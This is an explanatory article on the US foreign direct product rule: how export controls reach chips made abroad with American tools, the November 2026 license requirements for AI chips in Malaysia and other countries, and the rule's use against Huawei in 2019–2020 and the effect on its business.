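# The US foreign direct product rule and control over chips made in other countries

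## What is the rule, and why does chipmaking depend on American technology?

The foreign direct product rule extends United States export controls to certain goods, software and technology made in other countries using American technology, software or equipment. It applies even if the finished item has no American parts and never enters the United States. The rule, section 734.9 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has several versions, each written for particular products, countries or companies. Since 2020 the US government has used it mainly to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Other versions cover Russia, Belarus and Iran.

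For example, suppose a Malaysian company orders AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, for a data center in the state of Johor. The American company Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a server company there built them into racks that it will ship straight to Johor. Since November 19, 2026, that shipment has needed a US government license. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new requirement covers Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and US officials justified it by citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, responded that operators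 should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

### The vocabulary of export control

The foreign direct product rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern American exports of civilian and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. They cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as blueprints, process manuals and engineering formulas. The regulations don't cover published information or the results of open basic research.

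An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another, even if the item was never in the United States. Shipping the servers from Taiwan to Johor is a reexport. The EAR also cover transfers within a single foreign country, such as when the Malaysian company sells its servers to a neighboring company.

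A license is permission for such a transaction. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and some transactions need no application because the EAR contain standing exceptions for them. Sales that require a license can therefore still go ahead. The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China within six months, according to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

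Much confusion about the rule comes from mixing up whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it, with whether a given shipment of that item needs a license. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, warns against this mistake. The foreign direct product rule determines only jurisdiction; other parts of the EAR contain the license requirements. In the Malaysian case, the chips were under US jurisdiction before November 2026 because the version of the rule for advanced chips already covered shipments to anywhere in the world. BIS then added a license requirement for five more countries, which it could do quickly, without claiming any new authority over chips from Taiwan.

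Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. To classify items, BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a number. The number for the most advanced AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished items and components. In the same category, B marks the equipment that makes or tests electronics, C the materials, D the software and E the technology. The versions of the rule identify the American inputs mostly by D and E numbers and, in most cases, the foreign product by its own number. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99. Most ordinary consumer goods are in that class and usually need no license.

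BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations to which shipments need a license. The law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions* (2022) put the list at more than 1,600 entities, and for most of them BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse a license. Numbered footnotes on the list mark the organizations to which a special version of the foreign direct product rule applies.

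### What an item contains, and what made it

Under BIS's regulations, an item can be subject to the EAR in four main ways. It may be in the United States or passing through. It may be of American origin, in which case it stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The other two ways apply to items made abroad, and people often confuse them.

The de minimis rule turns on what a foreign item contains. If controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the item's value, the item is subject to the EAR. The share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and Cuba. Suppose a German company sells a measuring instrument for $100,000, and the instrument holds $20,000 worth of American parts that would need a license if shipped alone. The American share is 20 percent. By this test the instrument is outside the EAR on its way to Brazil and within them on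 its way to Iran. The company can also change the result. If it replaces enough American parts with German ones to bring their value down to $9,000, the instrument falls below both thresholds. (For some sensitive items, including certain chipmaking machines, BIS has set the threshold at zero, so that a single American chip inside can be enough.)

The foreign direct product rule applies to items based on what was used to make them. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts and still be subject to the EAR because the factory etched it on an American machine. Akin Gump compares the rule with financial sanctions, which reach foreign companies chiefly through their use of the US dollar, whereas the rule reaches them through their use of American equipment, software and technology. To avoid the rule, a manufacturer would have to change the tools in its factory, which for a chipmaker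 is a far larger job than changing the parts in its product.

Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, a law journal comment critical of the rule's growth, likens the rule's reach to contamination, in which American technology used at an early stage taints the final product, however slight the connection. The comparison is fair for a chip factory but goes too far as a general description. The EAR define a direct product as the "immediate product" of a technology or piece of software. Akin Gump reasons that an item would be an indirect product, and the rule would not apply, if a foreign technology outside the EAR stood between the American input and the final item, though it adds that every such case depends closely on its facts. The rule's reach rarely ends this way in chipmaking, because American inputs enter at so many separate points.

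### From design software to data center

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. A few companies handle each stage, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

| Stage | What happens | Leading companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Engineers specify the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) |
| Design software | Programs turn the specification into a layout that a factory can print | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) |
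| Chipmaking equipment | Machines coat, print, etch and inspect silicon wafers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Foundry | A contract manufacturer makes the processor | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) |
| Memory | Other factories make stacked high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Packaging and testing | A plant joins processor and memory in one unit and tests it | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) |
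| Servers | Assemblers build the units into racks for data centers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) |

Design software is the earliest American input in chipmaking and perhaps the hardest to see. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for people to arrange by hand. Engineers describe what the circuit should do in a specialized language, and the software converts that description into a network of logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks that signals will arrive on time. It also checks the layout against the foundry's manufacturing limits. Synopsys and Cadence, which make this software, are Californian companies. Siemens EDA, another supplier, has a German owner but grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company. So a chip that a foreign company designs abroad with its own staff will often still be the product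 of American software.

A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, puts each wafer through hundreds of steps. Most belong to a cycle that the factory repeats for each layer. A deposition machine lays down a film a few atoms to a few hundred atoms thick. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film beneath. Inspection machines then check for defects and measure whether the lines are in the right place. Applied Materials is strongest in deposition, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection, and all three are headquartered in California.

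The rule's reach depends more on three American companies being strong in three different steps of chipmaking than on the total American share of a factory's equipment. The rule counts any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, as a "major component" of a plant. Akin Gump reports that BIS treats equipment involved in any production stage as essential. A foundry could therefore buy 90% of its machines elsewhere, and its chips could still fall under the rule if it inspected them on an American machine produced from technology or software on the rule's lists.

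Lithography is the step that American companies do not lead. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the Californian companies in etching and deposition. But both companies' machines also contain American technology. One example is the laser in ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which engineers must replace when it wears out. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, names two suppliers of the laser, Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The article also quotes a notice in ASML's advertisement for service engineers in Shanghai that the job requires access to technology controlled under the EAR, so ASML has to screen applicants there under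 American regulations.

ChinaTalk concludes that all of these Dutch and Japanese tools rely on "some level of American technology". That is probably right, but it does not by itself put each machine under US law. An American laser inside a Dutch machine counts as content, so the first test is the de minimis rule. If ASML's engineers used American software or technology to build the machine, the relevant test is the foreign direct product rule. Two newer versions of that rule blur the distinction, because they also cover certain chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip from a factory with American tools, as nearly all complicated machines do.

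The version of the rule for advanced chips can also apply when the machine in the factory is foreign-made, provided that the machine is a direct product of the listed American technology or software. For example, a Japanese company could use such technology to build an etching machine in Japan and sell it to a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry's advanced chips could then be subject to the EAR, even though neither the machine nor the chips had ever been in the United States.

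The later stages of production follow the same pattern. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data, comes from factories that use the same kinds of deposition, etching and inspection tools. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a company's nationality doesn't reliably show where its products are made. Packaging and testing also count as production, which the EAR define to include assembly, inspection and testing. A server built with the chips has its own control-list number, 4A090, and the version of the rule for advanced chips covers it too. The shipment to Johor therefore needs a license even though it arrives as a rack of computers.

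China's chip factories also run on foreign machines. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, it stated that China's production of advanced AI chips depends on US and allied technology. Its chairman, Brian Mast, overstated this dependence when he argued for the bill, saying that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not. It also reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which US law forbids American toolmakers to do.

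### An old rule, seldom noticed before 2020

The rule is much older than this supply chain. Akin Gump date the first version to May 1959, trace the words "major component" to 1964, and say that the original rule took roughly its present form in 1996. Two other secondary accounts, Teter and Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it*, also give 1959. The first version's purpose is less clear. Teter describes a measure against military products, while Akin Gump identify it with today's "national security" version, which applies essentially to dual-use items. BIS added separate versions for military items in 2013 and for satellites in 2014.

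For most of that time, few people other than export-control lawyers had reason to know about the rule. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* calls it "arcane" and explains that it covered a foreign item only if the item would fall under national security controls and was the direct product of a small set of very highly controlled technologies. Even then, the item needed a license only for a few countries. An ordinary phone chip from Taiwan met none of these conditions, whatever machines the foundry had used. On May 15, 2020, BIS revised the rule to target Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment.

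## How does a chip made abroad come under US export law?

After the Huawei revision, versions of the rule lay in more than one part of the EAR until BIS (2022) gathered them into section 734.9. The current text, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, has a dozen working versions. (A thirteenth covers AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It has had nothing to apply to since November 2026, when, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS deleted the control-list number for them.)

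Each version of the rule sets two tests. Product scope concerns the item itself and the American technology or software behind it. Destination or end-user scope concerns where the item is going or who will receive it and, in most versions, what the seller knows about that. If an item meets both tests of the same version, it is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the shipment may require a license.

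### Two routes from American technology to a foreign chip

An item can meet the American half of product scope by being the direct product of technology or software on the list for that version of the rule. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024) counts processes and services, as well as goods, as direct products. Suppose a foundry in Singapore licenses a process recipe from an American chipmaker. The recipe gives the gases, temperatures and timings for each manufacturing step, and the chips made by following it are its direct products. If the recipe falls under a classification number on that list, the chips meet this part of the test.

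Design software is a harder case. Its immediate product is a layout file, which the foundry then uses to make the chip. A designer in Seoul who owns the layout could argue, following Akin Gump's reasoning about intervening foreign technology, that the chip is only an indirect product of the American program. The layout would then be subject to the EAR, but the chip would not, at least on this ground. The rule's wording allows that argument, but it makes no difference for most chips because they come under US export law by a second route.

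The second route covers items made in a plant outside the United States if the plant, or a major component of it, is itself a direct product of listed American technology or software. A chip qualifies, for example, if a major machine in the foundry that made it is a direct product of that technology, even if the foundry's engineers have never seen the technology itself.

This route covers nearly every advanced chip factory because one essential American machine is enough, whatever its share of the factory's cost. Suppose a $20 billion factory uses an essential $10 million inspection machine from KLA in California. The machine accounts for 0.05% of the factory's cost, but if KLA built it using technology or software on the list, every wafer the factory inspects on it meets this part of the test.

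The lists of inputs are also broad. In the versions written for chips, they include 3D001 and 3E001, the software and technology for the more sensitive electronics and chipmaking machines. They also include 3D991 and 3E991, the software and technology for ordinary chipmaking machines that BIS lets companies ship to most countries without a license. An ordinary American tool can therefore bring an advanced chip under the EAR. The text sets no age limit, so a machine that a foundry bought twenty years ago counts if it is still essential to production.

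(The two routes differ slightly in the origin of the input. In most of the chip-related versions, the direct route covers any listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, which can include some that foreign companies wrote. On the factory route, the technology or software behind the machine has to be of US origin.)

Companies have asked BIS which production equipment counts. In 2022 the bureau responded by putting double quotation marks around terms that the EAR define elsewhere, such as "equipment" and "technology", so that readers would know to look them up. The definition of a major component still depends on the word "essential".

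A foundry could in principle avoid the rule by setting up a separate line without American tools, because the rule concerns the machines that produced the particular item. It would have to replace every essential machine on that line, including those that only measure or test. For advanced chips, this means doing without Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The foundry would also have to find out whether its Dutch and Japanese suppliers had used listed American technology to build the replacements. Those suppliers may not have this information at hand and may not want to share it.

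To fall within the product scope of most versions of the rule, an item must be of a listed kind as well as made with American tools. Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to help make an AI processor, a modem for phones and a controller for car windows. The version for advanced computing covers only the AI processor, because its product list consists of advanced chips, computers and other assemblies that contain them, and related technology. The modem and the window controller come under the EAR only if another version applies, such as those for companies marked with footnote 1 or footnote 4 on the Entity List. These versions have no product list and cover any kind of item. One of them specifies that a wafer counts whether or not it is finished.

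### Destination, end user and knowledge

The older versions depend only on the item's destination, regardless of what the seller knows. The national security version, for instance, applies to items going to embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba, or to Country Group D:1, BIS's grouping of countries of national security concern, such as China and Russia.

Most of the newer versions of the foreign direct product rule apply if there is "knowledge" that the item is going to a certain place, company or use. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A salesperson who avoids asking where 10,000 processors are going may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

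A chip's legal status can therefore depend on what someone knows about where it will end up. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American machines to make a power chip and sells it to a Vietnamese company that makes phone chargers. If the foundry knows that Huawei ordered the chargers, the chip is subject to the EAR. An identical chip from the same wafer, sold for a European brand's chargers, is not subject to the EAR unless another version of the rule covers it.

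The example also shows that the end-user test can apply even if the listed company doesn't buy the chip. A chip meets the test if it will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that the company makes, buys or orders, or if someone will use the chip to develop or produce one. A machine that the Vietnamese company buys to test Huawei's chargers can also meet it. A deal can meet it even if the listed company is only an intermediary that takes delivery before the goods go to someone else.

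In September 2025, BIS extended these end-user tests to foreign companies that are at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organizations. Two months later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension until November 9, 2026. Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, the extension is now in force.

A distributor in Malaysia knows its customers but probably doesn't know which machines a foundry used to make a chip. To help with this, BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier confirms that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later sale met the destination or end-user test. The certificate is optional, and BIS warns companies not to rely on it as their only check. BIS can also tell a company directly that certain foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and that it needs a license to ship them. Officials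 may do this orally, but they must confirm it in writing within two working days.

### The main versions

The table covers the six versions that matter most for chips and for the rule's history. Footnote 1 of the Entity List marks Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 marks organizations, mostly Chinese, that BIS has linked to supercomputing and advanced computing.

| Version | American input | Foreign product | Trigger |
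| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security, 734.9(b) | US-origin technology or software that a recipient gets only after promising in writing not to pass it on to certain countries; on the factory route, technology only | Items with national security controls | Destination in Country Group D:1, E:1 or E:2 |
| Entity List footnote 1, 734.9(e)(1) | Listed software and technology for electronics, computers and telecommunications | Any item | Knowledge that a footnote 1 organization is party to the deal, or that the item will go into, or help to make, something it makes, buys or orders |
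| Entity List footnote 4, 734.9(e)(2) | The footnote 1 list, plus encryption software and technology | Any item | The same, for a footnote 4 organization |
| Advanced computing, 734.9(h) | The footnote 4 list, plus software for advanced AI computers | Advanced AI chips (3A090), computers containing them (4A090), related technology, and equivalent products listed under other numbers | Knowledge that the item is going anywhere in the world; or, for chip production technology, that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 developed it |
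| Supercomputer, 734.9(i) | Nearly the same as for footnote 4 | Any item | Knowledge that the item is for a supercomputer in, or on its way to, China or Macau, or for a part of one |
| Russia, 734.9(f) | US-origin software or technology anywhere on the Commerce Control List | Any item on that list or on two further lists of goods | Knowledge that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into a listed part made there or going there |

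The other six versions cover satellites, military items, military buyers and procurement networks in Russia and Belarus, Iran, and (in two versions) chipmaking equipment.

BIS publishes a fuller table, but it dates from August 7, 2024 and is out of date. It omits the two versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment, which BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) introduced that December. Its lists of American inputs also lack about half a dozen kinds of chipmaking software and technology that BIS has since added. The most important difference is in what triggers the advanced computing version. The table matches an older text of the regulation, in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, under which that version covered items going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, excluding countries that also belonged to certain groups of US partners,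 and items for companies anywhere in the world that had their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS replaced that list of destinations with "any location worldwide" in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the change. The text still includes the word "knowledge," but this rarely limits the rule's reach because every seller knows that a shipment is going somewhere. Whether an advanced AI chip falls under US jurisdiction therefore depends almost entirely on product scope.

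### From jurisdiction to a license

Once an item is subject to the EAR, the seller checks the separate license requirements. Each newer version of the rule cites the section of the EAR that contains its license requirements.

Under the Entity List versions of the rule, the test for jurisdiction is nearly the same as the test for whether a license is required. A footnote 1 organization's involvement in a deal brings a foreign-made item under the EAR, and section 744.11 requires a license for essentially the same reason. A foundry that determines that a chip for Huawei is subject to the EAR has therefore almost established that it needs a license.

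For advanced chips, US jurisdiction now extends worldwide, but the license requirements do not. Some apply to particular destinations, namely Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and, since November 2026, Malaysia and four other countries. Another depends on the buyer's nationality. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a license to sell advanced chips to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer is elsewhere. So a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Germany.

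BIS issued that guidance because companies were unsure whether the buyer requirement, which dates from November 2023, was still in force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that BIS had moved the requirement to a different section as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide. The question arose when the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the buyer requirement still applied.

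Each license requirement has a review policy for officials to follow when they assess applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts.

The policy for reviewing license applications can matter more than the license requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. It did not change US jurisdiction over the chips or the license requirement. This helps explain how the US government could approve nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months while keeping the chips under its controls.

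### A chip with no American designer

The Malaysian order described earlier began with an American company, Nvidia. Suppose instead that a company in Seoul designs an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor buys it. The designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign, and the chip contains no American parts.

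The EAR measure such a chip by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. If the chip carries out 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, well above the level at which BIS lists a data center chip under 3A090.

The first question is whether the chip is subject to the EAR. The de minimis rule doesn't make it so, because the chip has no American content. But the chip is of a kind listed in the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. The Korean designer couldn't easily avoid this by describing the chip as less advanced, because BIS (2026) presumes that certain advanced chips from a foundry fall under 3A090 unless the designer or packaging company meets set conditions. If the designer used American software, the direct route might apply, subject to the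 argument about layout files. The factory route is simpler, because it requires only one essential machine made with listed American technology, and TSMC etches, coats and inspects the wafers on machines from the Californian toolmakers. The rule covers destinations anywhere in the world, including Malaysia, so the chip is subject to the EAR.

Whether the shipment needs a license depends on the date and the buyer:

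| Shipment of the accelerator from Taiwan | Subject to the EAR? | License needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the Malaysian-owned data center in Johor, November 2024 | No | No |
| The same, October 2026 | Yes | Not in practice |
| The same, December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| To a US-owned data center in Johor, December 2026 | Yes | No, if the seller reports the shipment |
| To a German-owned data center in Germany, December 2026 | Yes | No, unless it will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
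| To a Chinese-owned data center in Germany, December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

In November 2024, the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule did not extend to Malaysia unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in a country such as China. By October 2026, it covered Malaysia more generally. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations at that point, but BIS had never enforced it. The new requirement took effect on November 19, 2026, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

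The chip, the factory and the machines are the same in every row. The United States has jurisdiction in five of the six rows, and in three of those five the seller can ship without a license. The sale to Germany is one of those three, but the chip remains subject to the EAR after it arrives. If the German company later sells its accelerators to a buyer in Thailand, that sale is a reexport and needs a license unless the buyer is American-owned.

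Shipping the chips through another country does not change their destination under the EAR. If TSMC ships them through Seoul in transit to Johor, the shipment counts as a reexport to Malaysia.

### Conduct that moves nothing

Every case so far involves an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Section 734.9 brings items under the EAR, and the license requirements then attach to those three kinds of movement. An in-country transfer is the broadest of them, since it includes any change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item never leaves the building. (A separate part of the EAR restricts some activities of American citizens and companies wherever they are, such as support for foreign weapons programs. It depends on who is acting, and the foreign direct product rule has no role in it.)

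A company that uses its own chips for their original purpose makes none of these movements. For a long time, BIS took the same view of a company that rented its chips out. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the conclusion in 2014. On that view, a data center in Johor could let a Chinese company train a model on accelerators that nobody could have shipped to that company without a license, because the company received the results of the computation while the chips stayed in Johor.

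The November 2026 rule narrows this opening by regulating the hardware behind the service. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For the Korean accelerator, that is 750 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000). If a data center already has its chips and later begins to serve such customers on that scale, BIS treats the new use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license.

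Wiley concludes that the new rule materially narrows the earlier opinions but does not entirely overturn them. That seems right, because the controls still depend on a physical chip being shipped or put to a different use. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is itself an export. BIS also made statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable, so the status of those rentals may remain in dispute for some time.

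The new requirement does not apply to a data center that rents 500 of the Korean accelerators to a Chinese company, or 50,000 of them to an Indian one. It also does not apply to a Malaysian company that trains a model of any size for itself on accelerators that it already owns and has always used for that purpose. Section 734.9 contains no test for the size of a training run, but BIS could attach conditions about such training to a license before the chips arrive, or write another end-use control as it did in November.

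## What did the rule do to Huawei?

In 2019 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and the second-largest maker of phones. It designed many of its own chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon but had no factory that could make the advanced ones, so TSMC made them in Taiwan.

The first major US restriction left that arrangement in place. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates, effective May 16, and BIS added another 46 affiliates that August. Sending any of them an item subject to the EAR then required a license, with a presumption of denial.

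BIS's main stated ground for adding Huawei to the Entity List was an indictment on 13 counts, including illegal exports of goods and banking services to Iran. A listing doesn't require a conviction. A committee of several US departments needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests. It can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. On November 24, 2026, seven and a half years after the listing, a New York jury convicted Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran and of stealing trade secrets (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury found it guilty on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and Huawei's lawyer said it would appeal (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese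 tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

The listing cut Huawei off from most American chips, and from Google's apps and services on new phones. But it applied only to items already subject to the EAR. The HiSilicon processors that TSMC made usually weren't, under either the de minimis rule or the old foreign direct product rule, so TSMC kept supplying Huawei for another year.

### How BIS closed the gaps

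On May 15, 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips made abroad from Huawei's own designs. Its notice in the Federal Register (2020) created footnote 1 of the Entity List and applied it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. If HiSilicon's engineers laid out a processor with listed American design software, the layout became subject to the EAR. If TSMC then used American machines to make the processor, and knew that it was destined for Huawei, the processor was subject to the EAR too. This was true even if the layout was not subject to the EAR, so Huawei could not have avoided the restriction on the processor by switching to Chinese design software.

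The May version of the rule covered a chip only if Huawei had designed it, so Huawei could still buy finished processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs phone chips and has TSMC make them. TSMC would make these processors in the same factory and with the same machines as it had used for Huawei's own designs.

Many chips also have several designers. Companies asked BIS how to trace each designer's contribution, and whether a chip counted as Huawei's design if Huawei had only specified what it should do. The word "destined" was another weak point, because a foundry could argue that a chip was destined for the independent contractor that would put it into a Huawei phone.

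BIS also identified a gap involving design rules, which foundries give their customers to specify such things as how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one. BIS wrote that listed companies were trying to use design rules derived from American technology to get their own chips made elsewhere. The May wording did not cover these design rules because Huawei had not written them.

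BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on August 17, dealt with all of these problems by making it irrelevant who designed the item. It replaced that criterion with the footnote 1 test, which still applies and depends on whether the seller knows that the item is for Huawei's products or their production, or that Huawei has any role in the deal.

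The table shows how the three measures treated four foreign-made items, assuming that each has little American content and comes from a factory with at least one essential machine that triggers the rule.

| Item | After May 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor that HiSilicon designed and TSMC makes for Huawei | No license needed | License needed | License needed |
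| Processor that MediaTek designed and TSMC makes, for a Huawei phone | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |
| Standard memory chip from a South Korean factory, for a Huawei phone | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |
| Standard power chip that a contractor buys for chargers Huawei has ordered | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |

The full title of the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* singles out the last three kinds of item, referring to a "wide swath" of off-the-shelf products. An industry association asked BIS to exempt radio and signal-conversion chips made with processes that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier, but BIS refused, saying it wanted to review every transaction.

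US officials gave two justifications for the August change. The Commerce Department (2020) called it a response to circumvention, and its secretary, Wilbur Ross, said Huawei had "worked through third parties" to use American technology. BIS also cited competition in its notice. American companies needed a license to sell Huawei a phone chip, while foreign companies could sell it a comparable one freely, and BIS called this an uneven playing field. The second justification is more convincing, because the May rule plainly did not cover standard chips, so buying one from MediaTek in June 2020 did not evade it.

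### How TSMC stopped

TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after May 15, the day the first of the 2020 rules took effect. On July 16, before BIS had issued its final rule, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in the company's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it did not plan to ship Huawei any wafers after September 14. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

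The September date came from a grace period in the May rule. Foundries had four months, until September 14, to finish and ship chips they had started before May 15. This gave Huawei time to build up stocks. AnandTech reported wide speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders with TSMC ahead of the ban, and an analyst on the TSMC call assumed shipments would be unusually high that summer. Neither gave a volume. For chips that came under the rule only in August, the grace period lasted four weeks. One company had asked for an extension to November to match a realistic production cycle, but BIS refused because no other producer had asked for more time.

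TSMC lost very little by complying. It told investors that it still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20% in 2020, in US dollars, because other customers were taking up the capacity Huawei had used. It also raised its planned investment for the year to $16–17 billion. An analyst asked whether TSMC would consider building an advanced production line without American technology, even if it took five or ten years. Executives answered that this would be "extremely difficult" and that they were not working on it.

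The US government would rarely have such favorable conditions for applying a rule like this again. The rule named a single company, whose orders TSMC could easily recognize. Only Samsung could have offered a comparable manufacturing process, and it also depended on American machines. Taiwan's government, which relies on American weapons and political support, did not tell its companies to resist. TSMC had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. On May 15, the same day as the rule, it announced plans for a factory in Arizona with federal and state support. A rule aimed at thousands of buyers, or one that threatened half of a foundry's sales, would have been much harder to apply.

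### The damage

Huawei's phone business shrank fastest. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, 189 million in 2020 and roughly 35 million in 2021. It was briefly the world's largest phone seller in the second quarter of 2020, with a fifth of the market, but its share fell to about 8% by the last quarter of that year.

Part of this decline came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor shipped more than 70 million phones a year, so the sale accounts for about a third of the drop between 2019 and 2021. But Huawei sold Honor because of the US restrictions. Under an owner not on the Entity List, Honor could buy chips again, and in 2021 it returned to using processors from the American company Qualcomm.

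Huawei's revenue fell from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion yuan (about $100 billion) in 2021. Li (2022), in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop*, reports that this was the first decline in the company's history. Net profit nevertheless rose 76% to 113.7 billion yuan, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. That profit is a poor measure of the health of the business because, as Li explains, it came from selling assets as well as from greater efficiency.

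### Which losses came from the rule?

Huawei faced other problems in those years. Its new phones lacked Google's services, governments were excluding it from their 5G networks, and there was a pandemic. The timing of the losses and the businesses they affected help separate these causes.

Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019, even though the company was on the Entity List for more than half of the year. It grew by about 4% in 2020 and fell by 29% in 2021, the first full year without TSMC as a supplier. This timing suggests that the listing alone was not enough to cause the fall.

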